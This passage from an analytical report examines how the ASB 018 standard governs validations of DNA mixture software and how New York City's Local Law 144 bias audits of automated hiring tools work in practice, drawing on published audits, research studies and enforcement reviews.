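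The 2021 results also suggest that such a rule would miss many five-person mixtures. Analysts recognised only 15 of the 40. They judged the other 25 to have three or four contributors, so the rule would have allowed them, and in those 25 mixtures the software wrongly excluded 54 of 125 true contributors. Analysts may have become better at counting since then, but a limit that depends on their estimates should be tested with analysts making those estimates, and two of the five audits didn't include such a test.

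### What an outsider could check

The AAFS Standards Board wanted third parties to be able to examine and reproduce a laboratory's tests. It made keeping records mandatory, but used weaker wording about keeping them for outsiders. It is "incumbent upon" a laboratory to keep results for that purpose, and the results "should" be detailed enough to reproduce. Laboratories must have a summary of the types of samples the developer tested, but no clause requires a similar summary of the samples they tested themselves.

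In their reports, all five laboratories described the samples for their main error tests as "varying" in features such as the amount of DNA and the proportions of the mixture, often without giving the full ranges. In 2016 the New York laboratory wrote that non-contributors had received very low or zero ratios. It supplied scatterplots, which show several false positives, but not the exact figures. A defence expert could see from the plots that there were errors, but not how serious they were.

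### What judges do with a validation

In many American courts, a judge first decides whether scientific evidence is reliable enough for a jury to hear. Jin and colleagues describe two federal cases in which the laboratory's validation protected the defendant. In *United States v. Ortiz* (2024) and *United States v. Johnston* (2025), the courts excluded DNA results because the samples fell outside the bounds set by the laboratories' own validations. In *United States v. Lewis* (2020), a court excluded some of the evidence for the same reason and admitted the rest.

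Compliance with a standard can help get evidence admitted in court. Federal judges consider, among other things, whether standards govern a technique. In *United States v. Anderson* (2023), the court found that the software complied with the relevant standards, including one from the AAFS board, and counted this in favour of admitting the evidence. Developers also take an interest in ASB 018. Cybergenetics, which makes STRmix's main rival, published *TrueAllele® Casework System* (2023), a nine-page document about its product that bears the standard's title.

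A vague standard can therefore hurt a defendant in two ways. The prosecution can cite compliance with it, and if the laboratory never stated a range, the defence will find it harder to argue that the sample fell outside one. Jin and colleagues quote a warning from 2020 that judges may not look beyond the existence of a standard and may take conformity to a "vacuous" one as a sign of scientific validity. *Anderson* doesn't establish how often this happens, because it is a single case and compliance was only one of the factors the judge weighed.

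### How far five reports can support the finding

Jin and colleagues expected about 100 such audits to exist in the United States but found five in the repository. Others are public elsewhere. For example, the San Diego police laboratory has posted *STRmix v2.6 Validation and Performance Check* (2019) on the city's website, and the FBI Laboratory published its validation, which used more than 300 profiles, in a scientific journal as *Internal Validation of STRmix (TM) for the Interpretation of Single Source* (2017). Laboratories that publish may be more careful than those that don't, so the five audits may be better than average.

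The five reports are similar partly because their writers used a template from STRmix's developers and the same older guidelines. The findings may also hold for other laboratories that used these documents, but there is less reason to extend them to other software. In *Ortiz* and *Johnston*, the courts did find bounds in the laboratories' validations, which is evidence against generalising too far.

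Reports are also an incomplete record of what laboratories do, as New York's five-person rule shows. Two of the study's authors, Dan Krane and Nathaniel Adams, often testify as expert witnesses in cases that involve this software. They know the practice well but came to the study with views about its risks, which the authors disclose.

Only Maryland claimed to comply with ASB 018. Three of the reports were finished before the standard came out, and New York's 2021 report doesn't mention it. It would be unfair to blame those laboratories for missing goals that nobody had yet set or that they hadn't adopted. Jin and colleagues instead use the reports to argue that if audits designed without the standard already satisfy it, laboratories can comply without changing much.

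The AAFS Standards Board's *Approval of ASB 018* (2018) records a complaint that a 2018 draft still wasn't retroactive for laboratories that had already validated their software. In the published version, laboratories "are advised" to review their validations. None of the three laboratories with older reports had added an updated one to the repository.

All of this depends on the permissive reading of the standard, and a stricter reader might have failed some of the reports. At least one laboratory seems to have read it more strictly. According to the Texas Forensic Science Commission's *OSAC Registry Standard Details*, a state laboratory in Texas listed its adoption of ASB 018 as partial from October 2023 to May 2025 because it hadn't yet implemented the provisions on documentation and proof of conformity.

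But the standard leaves the decision about conformity to the laboratory's own technical leader, who has a strong incentive to choose the easier reading, so the permissive approach is more realistic than it first looks. One convincing example is also enough to show that an unsatisfactory audit can comply, and Maryland's comes close. The laboratory claimed compliance, used the true number of contributors and described a 16% false-negative rate as expected. The study can't show how common such audits are, or whether any led to a wrongful conviction.

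### Rewriting the requirements

Jin and colleagues want standards to specify responsibilities, minimum work and intermediate steps, but they didn't draft new clauses. The last column of the table lists possible clauses that would follow their advice.

| What ASB 018 requires | The least that passed | A version an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| The laboratory "shall validate" the system. | Some part in running or reviewing the tests | Name who made the samples, estimated the contributors, ran the software and wrote the report. |
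| "Address" accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and precision. | Any passage that addresses each one | Publish the highest acceptable error rates before testing, and report which types of sample met them. |
| "Consider" the effect of a wrong number of contributors. | Any passage that considers it | Measure error rates using estimates from the analysts who will do the casework. |
| Use samples that represent intended casework. | A claim that the software suits the laboratory's purpose | Write down the intended range first, including relatives and degraded DNA, and test all of it. |
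| Perform "sufficient" studies. | Two samples | State the failure rate to rule out, and test enough samples of each type to do so. |

The words "address" and "consider" weaken the standard most, because they require attention rather than a result. A laboratory can consider a problem without learning how large it is. ASB 018 also contains requirements that an outsider can verify. Laboratories must record the software settings for every analysis, and they must check their settings on different data from the data they used to choose them. Neither requirement forces every laboratory to work in the same way.

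Stricter clauses would require more testing. The larger of the two test sets, New York's, had 40 five-person mixtures, but ruling out a 2% failure rate would take at least 149 tests without a failure. A small laboratory might reasonably decide not to analyse such mixtures. That would be a good outcome if the laboratory put the decision in writing, since a judge could then hold it to that limit.

Who writes the standard also matters. Jin and colleagues expect laboratories to ask for efficient use of their resources, biologists to want larger and more varied test sets, and defence lawyers to want fuller records. They argue for including defence lawyers in particular, because their job is to look for weaknesses in the evidence. They give no example of a standard that improved in this way, so the recommendation rests on their diagnosis of what went wrong.

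The AAFS Standards Board is revising the standard. It announced the revision in its *ASB Newsletter* (2025) in September 2025, about seven months before Jin and colleagues presented their study. According to OSAC (2025), which keeps the US registry of forensic standards, the new edition will also cover how laboratories develop and verify their casework protocols. It would then apply to documents like the one that contains New York's five-person rule. On 23 November 2026, the board's page for *ANSI/ASB Standard 018* (2020) still listed the first edition as the published one.

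## New York City's hiring-tool audits: what the published reports contain

The DNA-software standard requires laboratories to "address" accuracy but lets them decide what to calculate. For hiring software, New York City specified the figures an auditor must calculate and made employers publish them, so outsiders can read the audits and judge how much specifying the figures helps.

### What Local Law 144 requires

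The City Council passed *Local Law 144* in November 2021, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. It was the first law of its kind in the United States, according to the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026). An employer or employment agency may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has audited the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the latest audit on its website before using the tool. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation. The penalty is up to $500 for the first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one.

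At least ten business days before using such a tool, an employer must tell candidates who live in the city that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process if there is one, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

In its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection limited the law to tools whose output the employer relies on alone, weights more heavily than any other factor, or uses to overrule other conclusions, including those reached by a person. An employer that gives the tool's score the same weight as a recruiter's rating can therefore skip the audit.

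An auditor counts as independent if it had no part in developing, distributing or using the tool and neither works for nor has a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. The city keeps no list of approved auditors, and a vendor can arrange the audit of its own product. Companies can therefore pick their auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the ordinary scheme.

### The required figures

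For a tool that selects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and its impact ratio, which is that rate divided by the highest rate of any group. The groups are men and women, each racial or ethnic group, and combinations such as Black women. These rows come from the department's worked example, in which a vendor supplies data from several employers.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
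|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 797 | 412 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 408 | 204 | 50% | 0.97 |
| Black or African American | 390 | 170 | 44% | 0.84 |
| Native American or Alaska Native | 41 | 18 | 44% | 0.85 |

Other tools score each applicant, and the employer decides whom to interview. For these, the auditor finds the median score of all the applicants and calculates each group's scoring rate, which is the share of the group above that median. The impact ratio is the group's scoring rate divided by the highest group's scoring rate. In the department's second example, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit". 37.5% of white applicants score above the median, compared with 64.2% of Hispanic applicants, so the ratio for white applicants is 0.58.

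The auditor may leave a group out of the ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must justify this and still publish the group's size and rate. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) object that the exemption excludes groups the law should protect. Women of two or more races, for example, make up only 1.8% of the city's population in census figures. Both work for Eticas.ai, which sells software for complying with the law, but their objection has merit. A ratio based on ten people means little, but the 2% threshold also lets an auditor omit a group of 1,900 from a pool of 100,000 applicants. A minimum number of people would make more sense than a percentage.

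### What the law leaves out

An employer can publish a ratio of 0.58 and go on using the tool. The department confirms in its answers to common questions, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law "does not require any specific actions" in response to an audit. The law also sets no passing ratio. The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines, and even there it isn't the legal test for discrimination.

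The department reminds employers that federal, state and city laws against discrimination still apply, so any consequences of an audit's results have to come from those laws. A 2025 executive order has put consequences under federal law in doubt by calling for scrutiny of disparate-impact liability, under which an employer can be liable for unequal results it didn't intend. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues write in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) that the effect on employment policy remains unclear.

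The mandatory figures cover only sex, race and ethnicity, so a tool can screen out older or disabled applicants without changing the figures. The auditor also does not have to check whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that selected applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 if enough people applied. As Cen and Alur note, the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

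### Auditing a tool before its first use

The audit must normally use historical data, meaning data from the tool's use on real candidates. An employer about to use a tool for the first time has no such data, so the rules allow it to rely on an audit that uses either other employers' historical data or test data, which means any data that isn't historical. If nobody has used the tool yet, the audit can only use test data.

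The department has set no requirements for test data, saying it wants to allow flexibility while best practices develop. The published summary only has to explain where the data came from and why the auditor didn't use historical data. The auditor decides when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, a phrase the department has declined to define.

So the evidence can be weakest when an audit could still keep a faulty tool away from applicants. The employer's own results don't have to appear until the next audit, up to a year later, and perhaps not even then. In one of the department's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months and still has too little data for an audit. It may pool its records with those of other employers or use test data again. A small employer could keep relying on pooled or test data for years.

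Test data can be good evidence. An employer could run a new tool on last year's applicants, whose race and sex it had recorded, much as the hypothetical county runs its benefit tool on old applications. The rules count this as test data because the tool wasn't in use when those people applied. Data on made-up applicants also counts as test data, and the rules don't require the employer to prefer data on real ones.

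### How researchers found 116 audits

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected every audit its six authors could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The authors work at three universities and at the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against discrimination in hiring.

The researchers knew of no public city repository of audit reports, so they spent hundreds of hours searching employers' careers pages, privacy policies and job advertisements, as well as auditors' websites. One report on an auditor's site sometimes led them to others. Employers and auditors often replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. One report still disappeared before they had checked their data against it.

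The researchers found 44 reports from 31 organisations. Because one report can cover several tools or jobs, they counted each tool and position separately, which gave 116 audits. They extracted the tables with software or by hand and checked every entry against the original. Where a published selection rate didn't match the numbers of applicants and selections in the same table, they recorded the figures as published.

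| What the researchers found | Share |
|---|---|
| Historical data used | 75% of reports |
| Test data used | 16% of reports |
| Type of data unclear | 9% of reports |
| Race or sex missing for some applicants | 83% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio below 0.8 | 53% of audits |
| At least one impact ratio above 1 | 54% of audits |
| Date of the tool's first use not found | 86% of audits |
| Job or position not found | 62% of audits |

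The percentages describe a small group of companies. Three auditors (Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI) produced more than half of the reports, so one auditor's practices can shift a percentage considerably.

The collection also provides no information about unpublished audits. An employer that gets a bad result can drop the tool and keep the audit private, in which case the published audits would look better than the rest. A missing report doesn't prove a breach, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, as Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Null Compliance*.

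### Ratios below four-fifths

A little over half of the audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. Wright and colleagues had earlier found that 96% of the 386 ratios in 13 reports were above 0.8. The two findings are compatible because each audit contains many ratios, and one ratio below 0.8 is enough to include an audit in the first figure.

In the department's example of a selection tool, one of the 23 ratios is below 0.8. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Federal guidance, as Bommasani and colleagues apply it, also includes a test of whether a gap is statistically significant, which New York's rules don't require.

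Gerchick and colleagues looked separately at results by sex, by race and by the two combined, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of these sets. None of the low ratios came from comparing men and women alone. In 41% of the sets with a low ratio, a tool favoured a white group over a non-white one by more than the four-fifths rule allows. The others showed no clear pattern. The 53% does not measure the share of tools that discriminate.

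Ratios above 1 should be impossible, because the law's definition divides every rate by the highest one. Most of those published came from DCI Consulting Group's audits of tools sold by HireVue. The firm combined data in a way that sometimes led it to divide by a rate other than the highest. In another audit, the comparison group apparently had to make up more than 2% of the data, so a smaller group with a higher rate got a ratio above 1. Dividing by a lower rate makes every group's ratio larger. If the highest rate is 60% but the auditor divides by 50%, a group with a rate of 42% gets a ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.70.

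### Applicants of unknown race or sex

Auditors leave applicants out of the ratios if their race or sex is unknown. In several audits, they excluded far more people for this reason than they included.

Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 applicants from group A (50%) and 90 of 200 from group B (45%). The impact ratio for B is 0.90. The tool also rejected 100 applicants whose group nobody recorded. An auditor who followed the rules would publish 0.90 whichever group they belong to. If all 100 belong to B, the tool selected 90 of 300, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.60. If just 26 belong to B and the rest to neither group, the ratio is still below 0.8, since 90 of 226 is 39.8%. If all 100 belong to A, A's rate falls to 40% and A becomes the less selected group.

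The rules do require the auditor to publish the number of people left out, but not how many of them the tool selected. A reader can therefore only work out a range. If a group has n known applicants, of whom the tool selected s, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's selection rate lies between these limits:

s / (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (n + x)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated this range for each group and divided it by the published rate of the most selected group. They found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants whose group was unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When they assumed that these applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest, the figure fell to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many ratios are actually below 0.8, but both show that many of the published ratios are much less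 certain than their two decimal places suggest.

The department's own example has the same problem because it leaves out 250 people of unknown sex or race. If 22 of them were Black applicants whom the tool had rejected, the ratio for Black applicants would drop from 0.84 to just under 0.80.

The department forbids auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex from, say, a name. This avoids one source of error, but better figures then depend on more employers asking for the information and more applicants providing it. Auditors could at least publish the selection rate for applicants whose race or sex is unknown, as Gerchick and colleagues recommend, which would narrow the range.

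### Whose results the figures describe

Seven of the 44 reports used test data. Some auditors generated fake scores for applicants with a standard random-number function. Any difference between groups in such scores is due to chance, so the ratios would have been much the same for any tool. Another audit used test data in which every group had the same selection rate.

The 33 reports with historical data had a different weakness. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that had posted the report. The department lets an auditor combine records from many employers, even if they hired for different types of position. But employers set their own cutoffs, so one tool can treat groups equally at one company and unequally at another. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all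 on HireVue tools. This may well be lawful pooling, but a job applicant couldn't tell that from JetBlue's report.

Bommasani and colleagues measured how much pooling can hide. They obtained about 4.2 million applications handled by pymetrics, the company whose paid-for audit prompted an open letter from researchers. The applications were for 1,746 positions at 156 employers from 2018 to 2022. Applicants play online games, and software recommends some of them to the employer. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

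With all the applications combined, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, and the ratios for every other racial group were also above 0.8. The researchers then examined each position separately, counting a ratio as adverse impact only if it was below 0.8 and statistically significant. They found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions with enough data. The affected positions had received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. If the software had recommended Black applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of their applications would have gone forward.

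Pooling data can hide disparities that cancel out across employers. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of software that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses. They point out that federal guidelines call for assessing each job separately, and that New York's example of pooled data may conflict with this approach.

The pymetrics data come from many countries and mostly predate the law, so the 10.6% is weak evidence about tools in New York today. The comparison between pooled and separate figures is still strong evidence, because it uses the same software and the same applicants both times. The researchers probably undercounted the affected positions, since about 60% of applicants hadn't given their race and positions with too few answers were left out of the count.

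If each position were measured separately, small employers would often have too few applicants for a reliable ratio, which is presumably one reason to allow pooling. An auditor could publish both the pooled and the separate figures and mark the positions with too few applicants to judge.

### When the median hides a gap

The department first proposed that auditors of scoring tools compare groups' average scores. It later switched to comparing the share of each group that scored above the median. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in a paper also titled *Local Law 144*, argued that neither measure reliably detects bias, because both reduce a range of scores to one number.

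In one of their examples, two groups have bell-shaped scores centred on 50, but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose group A's scores have a standard deviation of 5 and group B's have a standard deviation of 15. Half of each group scores above the median of 50, so the required ratio is exactly 1. The table shows what happens if the employer uses a different cutoff.

| Cutoff | Group A above it | Group B above it | Impact ratio of the less selected group |
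|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 74.8% | 0.76 (B) |
| 50, the median | 50% | 50% | 1.00 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 25.2% | 0.09 (A) |

An employer that interviews only people with scores above 60 would interview almost no one from group A, even though its audit would show perfect equality. A cutoff of 40 would disadvantage group B instead.

Real scores are rarely this extreme. Filippi and colleagues also studied 77,460 candidates whom a recruitment company had scored with ten models, using a cutoff of 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. They made 20 comparisons between the ratios at that cutoff and the ratios at the median, one for sex and one for ethnicity with each model. In 16 of them, the two measures agreed on whether each group passed the four-fifths rule. In three, only the cutoff gave a ratio low enough to fail. For instance, one model gave people of two or more races a ratio of 0.85 at the median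 and 0.75 at the cutoff. In the last comparison, only the median gave a failing ratio.

So the median was usually a reasonable guide at this company, probably because its cutoff was near the middle of the scores. It would be a worse guide for an employer that interviews only the top 5%.

Filippi and colleagues propose two replacements. One averages the impact ratio over every possible cutoff, and the other gives the share of cutoffs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. All four authors worked at Holistic AI, which sells audits under this law, and more complicated measures could mean more work for such firms. Their mathematical objection is easy to check independently, though. They concede that if the employer's cutoff is known, the auditor should use it. That is the better rule for most audits, and it needs no new statistics. The proposed measures would be useful where an employer has no fixed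 cutoff or a vendor's customers all choose different ones.

### What companies made of the results

The law doesn't require auditors to give a verdict, but some companies supplied one. A dashboard for one tool marked results green, yellow or red, and all of them were green, although the audit used only test data. Another vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but Gerchick and colleagues could not find the number of applicants in each group in the audit's public version.

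BABL AI, whose staff designed the criterion audit, stated whether tools had "passed", even in audits that lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which the firm had failed a tool in any respect. The firm may have been lenient, but a client whose tool failed would also have every reason to fix it and commission another audit before publishing anything. Readers can't tell whether a tool that passed had failed an earlier audit.

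Even a complete and accurate report would describe only one step in hiring. As Galdon Clavell and González Sendino write, a model may show who ranked highly, but not who was offered the job. The reports also don't show whether an employer changed its tool because of an audit, or whether any applicant was treated more fairly as a result. Researchers would need employers' records or accounts from applicants to find out.

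### Ten recommendations

Gerchick and colleagues make ten recommendations for future laws:

1. The enforcing agency should keep all audits on one public web page, and employers should post theirs at a standard address.
2. Employers should keep old audits online.
3. Audits should be machine-readable and accessible, and give the tool's version, its date of first use and the period the data cover.
4. Auditors should examine more groups, such as older, disabled and pregnant applicants.
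5. Auditors should get more than black-box access where feasible.
6. Auditors should report results for applicants of unknown race or sex, and calculate how far the missing data could change each ratio.
7. Auditors should explain how they combined data, and use measures that reflect employers' real cutoffs.
8. Public guidelines should govern how an auditor reaches an overall verdict.
9. Employers should disclose who reviewed the audit and how they make decisions about bias.
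10. Employers should have to register a compliant audit before using a tool, and the agency should enforce the law with clear penalties.

The sixth and seventh would do the most to improve the figures, and auditors could adopt much of both now, since New York's rules are only a minimum. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, who have to rely on data from the companies they audit, propose that regulators pick a small share of audits at random and run the systems again to verify the data, much as engineers re-checked readings in Gujarat.

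The tenth recommendation is weaker than it first appears. Gerchick and colleagues criticise the law for not requiring any action after a bad result, but they don't say what result should keep a tool out of use. An employer could register a flawless audit that found a ratio of 0.58 and start screening applicants the same day. To prevent that, the law would also need to set a limit that tools must meet before use.

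## Compliance and enforcement in practice, and what auditors say

Published audits come only from employers that chose to publish. Researchers have searched for missing reports and interviewed auditors to find out about the rest. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, has also examined how the city enforces the law.

### Searching for reports as a job seeker would

In October and November 2023, about four months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University look for audit reports and candidate notices from 391 employers. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates. After an hour's training, the students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might, searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. The researchers then checked the students' findings.

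The search produced 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers had posted both.

Students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for a report, often without success. Employers put the documents in page footers, drop-down menus and careers FAQs, among privacy notices and diversity statements. Fewer than a third of the documents that students flagged as possible audit reports were audit reports. Some apparent notices said the employer didn't rely solely on automated tools, which isn't enough to exempt it from the law.

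The students didn't apply for any jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. Also, employers that hire Cornell graduates offer mostly professional jobs, and warehouses or shops may behave differently. But a year later, a longer search by Gerchick and colleagues had still found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, or roughly ten companies.

### Null compliance

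Wright and colleagues argue that these counts can't show mass law-breaking, because an outsider who finds no report cannot tell whether the employer needed one. They call this situation *null compliance*, a term that describes only what the public can know. They list seven possible explanations for a missing report or notice, and the second column of the table shows how the law applies to each.

| What may have happened | Is the employer within the law? |
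|---|---|
| It doesn't use an automated hiring tool. | Yes |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law. | No, if the law covers the tool |
| It uses one and has decided that the law doesn't cover it. | Only if it is right |
| It uses a covered tool while still looking for an auditor. | No |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce its legal risk. | No, if it uses the tool |
| It sends the notice by email or post. | Yes, but the audit summary must still be online |
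| It posted the documents where nobody can find them. | Doubtful, since the summary must be conspicuous |

The third explanation causes the most trouble, because the law covers a tool only if the employer gives its output enough weight. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer does, because they can't observe how recruiters make decisions. The magazine publisher Consumer Reports emailed employers on the researchers' behalf, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them, which may have been true of all 23.

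Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If it covered 20 of the 391 employers, the 18 reports would mean that 90% had posted one, but if it covered 200, only 9% had. Both figures assume that the law covered every employer that posted a report. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying that its tool wasn't covered.

Wright and colleagues would define a covered tool by its purpose. Any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, regardless of how much weight the employer gave the score. That would remove most of the guesswork, but it would also require audits of tools that hardly affect decisions. A less burdensome change would be to require employers that consider themselves exempt to file a short statement naming the tool and explaining why they are exempt. An investigator could then check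 the explanation, and a false one would itself be a breach.

### Complaints that didn't arrive

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has mostly waited for complaints. To make one, applicants have to suspect that software screened them, know that a law applies, and reach the right office. According to Wright and colleagues, they can't sue under the law themselves.

The Comptroller's staff reviewed the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published their findings in December 2025. They called the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). They made test calls to 311, the city's general helpline, to see whether complaints would reach the department, and 75% of the calls never did.

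Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that an operator told one test caller to take the complaint to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. Staff didn't record most of the calls as complaints about hiring tools, and the website didn't explain how to file one. The department's records often omitted what a complaint was about or how it ended.

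In June 2025, the department's then commissioner, Vilda Vera Mayuga, told the City Council that the department had not received a significant number of complaints. *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (2025) describes an "education-first approach" and says the department was not an expert in either AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The lack of expertise and resources is a real handicap, but with three in four test calls misrouted, the low number of complaints is weak evidence about employers' behaviour. The state auditors criticised the department for never finding out why the number was so low.

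### Thirty-two companies, checked twice

The department had also reviewed 32 companies whose audits were already public and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how the companies had posted the results.

The two reviews covered the same companies, so differences between employers can't explain the gap. According to DLA Piper, the department hadn't used its formal "Enforcement Workbook" or consulted the city's Office of Technology and Innovation. That office had helped the department write the rules, so the expertise Mayuga said it lacked was available elsewhere in the city government.

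The 17 violations remain "potential" because nobody has ruled on them. A single company may account for more than one, and some may reflect differing interpretations of loosely defined terms. The department and the state auditors started with companies that had published audits, using work by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union to identify them. The count therefore doesn't measure violations among employers that published no audit. The Comptroller's staff did look for such employers in federal discrimination cases and consumer complaints, leads the department hadn't routinely followed.

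Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which produced many of the published audits. The state auditors may have questioned some of the firm's work, and the firm could gain business if employers expect stricter enforcement. Their main figures agree with DLA Piper's, although law firms also benefit when clients worry about enforcement.

### What the department agreed to change

The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The department accepted ten in full and one in part. It promised to publish clear instructions for complaints, train staff across its divisions, and track each complaint from receipt to outcome. It also said it would consult the technology office, monitor whether employers renewed their yearly audits, and investigate by interviewing people, reading system documentation, and asking for demonstrations of the tools.

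The department declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding breaches that nobody had complained about. It also would not commit to investigating all the potential violations the Comptroller had found, though it might look at some. It said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources.

The changes the department accepted should improve how it handles the cases it receives. But applicants have little reason to complain about an employer that uses a covered tool and posts nothing, so that kind of breach is likely to stay hidden unless the department looks for it.

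It isn't entirely clear how far the department may investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues write that the law gives it no power to do so, while Timko and Schmidt report that the law allows proactive enforcement but the department rarely uses it. The second account is more convincing because the department, in its reply to the Comptroller, blamed a lack of resources for its reliance on complaints.

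### Enforcement in 2026

Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the department's commissioner in January 2026. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) lists early actions including a lawsuit over delivery workers' wages, a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms, and a judgment with over $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job seekers illegal fees. None of these actions enforced the hiring-tool law, which also covers employment agencies.

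In August, a legal briefing from the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still presented the Comptroller's audit as the main development under Local Law 144. Levine then set out an AI strategy that stressed enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's October article *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reported that the department had gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and advised companies to make a list of their automated hiring tools. Meanwhile, in *Local Law No. 25* (2026), the City Council ordered a study of how such tools affect employees.

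The department is now better equipped to enforce Local Law 144 than it was when it answered the Comptroller, but there is no readily available public record of a fine or lawsuit under the law in 2026. Some investigations may have stayed private.

The law had some effect without fines. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers avoided the tools altogether, and one company told Wright and colleagues that it didn't use them for jobs in the city. Whether this helped applicants depends on what the employers did instead. Recruiters who read applications themselves may be more biased than the software, and employers don't have to publish impact ratios for recruiters.

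### What auditors said in interviews

Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Auditing Work* that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime. They invited 42 people and interviewed 16 auditors and other experts between July and December 2023. Two of the researchers coded each interview by theme.

One reason was that the law left key terms vague. Auditors often had to help work out what the definitions meant, including whether a tool "substantially assists" a decision. The researchers read the definition of machine learning as excluding a system whose weights someone set by hand, even if that person chose them to discriminate. An interviewee pointed out that the daily fine might apply to each candidate. For an employer screening 200 people, the maximum would then rise from $1,500 to $300,000 a day.

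Groves and colleagues blame industry lobbying for narrowing the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. They read the 46 public comments on the final round of rule-making, some of which their own team had helped write, and counted 13 civil society groups, seven developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms, three job platforms and few labour organisations. These counts don't measure influence on the city, so the claim about lobbying needs other evidence.

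Interviewees disagreed widely about who counts as a legitimate auditor. The researchers identified four auditor roles, each offering different services. The law requires only a report, so auditors who want to reduce bias have to find other ways, such as selling advice on governance or model design. That advice may help applicants more than the report does. But an auditor who helps redesign a tool may no longer count as independent at the next audit, and consulting income gives the auditor another reason to keep the client happy, as it did for Enron's auditor.

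The auditors also had great difficulty getting data. The law places its duties on employers, partly because many software companies are outside the city's jurisdiction, but those companies usually hold the model and its records. An employer's auditor therefore has to ask for help from a company that isn't legally required to give it. A standard could bar employers from buying a tool unless the company selling it has agreed to give auditors the access they need.

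These interviews took place in the law's first six months, and some auditors with published reports declined to take part. Practice may have improved since, but the problems with scope and access come from the text of the law, so experience alone is unlikely to solve them.

### Clients who pay for an audit and don't publish it

Several auditors told Groves and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues, who report these accounts from what they call a companion study, explain that a lawyer might advise against posting because a federal agency or a rejected applicant could use a low impact ratio as evidence in a discrimination case. The fine for not posting is $1,500 a day, or at most $547,500 a year, and Wright and colleagues expect a discrimination case to cost much more.

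They cite a less dramatic example, the tutoring company iTutorGroup, which settled a federal age-discrimination case for $365,000 in 2023. Their argument doesn't depend on a huge settlement, because the department rarely took any action. An employer that kept its audit private therefore had little reason to expect any fine, let alone the maximum.

Legislators could offer a safe harbour, meaning protection for employers that publish. Wright and colleagues note that no federal body has offered one. But New York's law attaches no consequence to a bad result, so a broad safe harbour would remove the main legal risk of continuing to use a biased tool. It would be safer to protect employers for a limited period, on condition that they fix the tool. The US board that oversees financial auditors does something similar when it keeps certain weaknesses confidential for 12 months.

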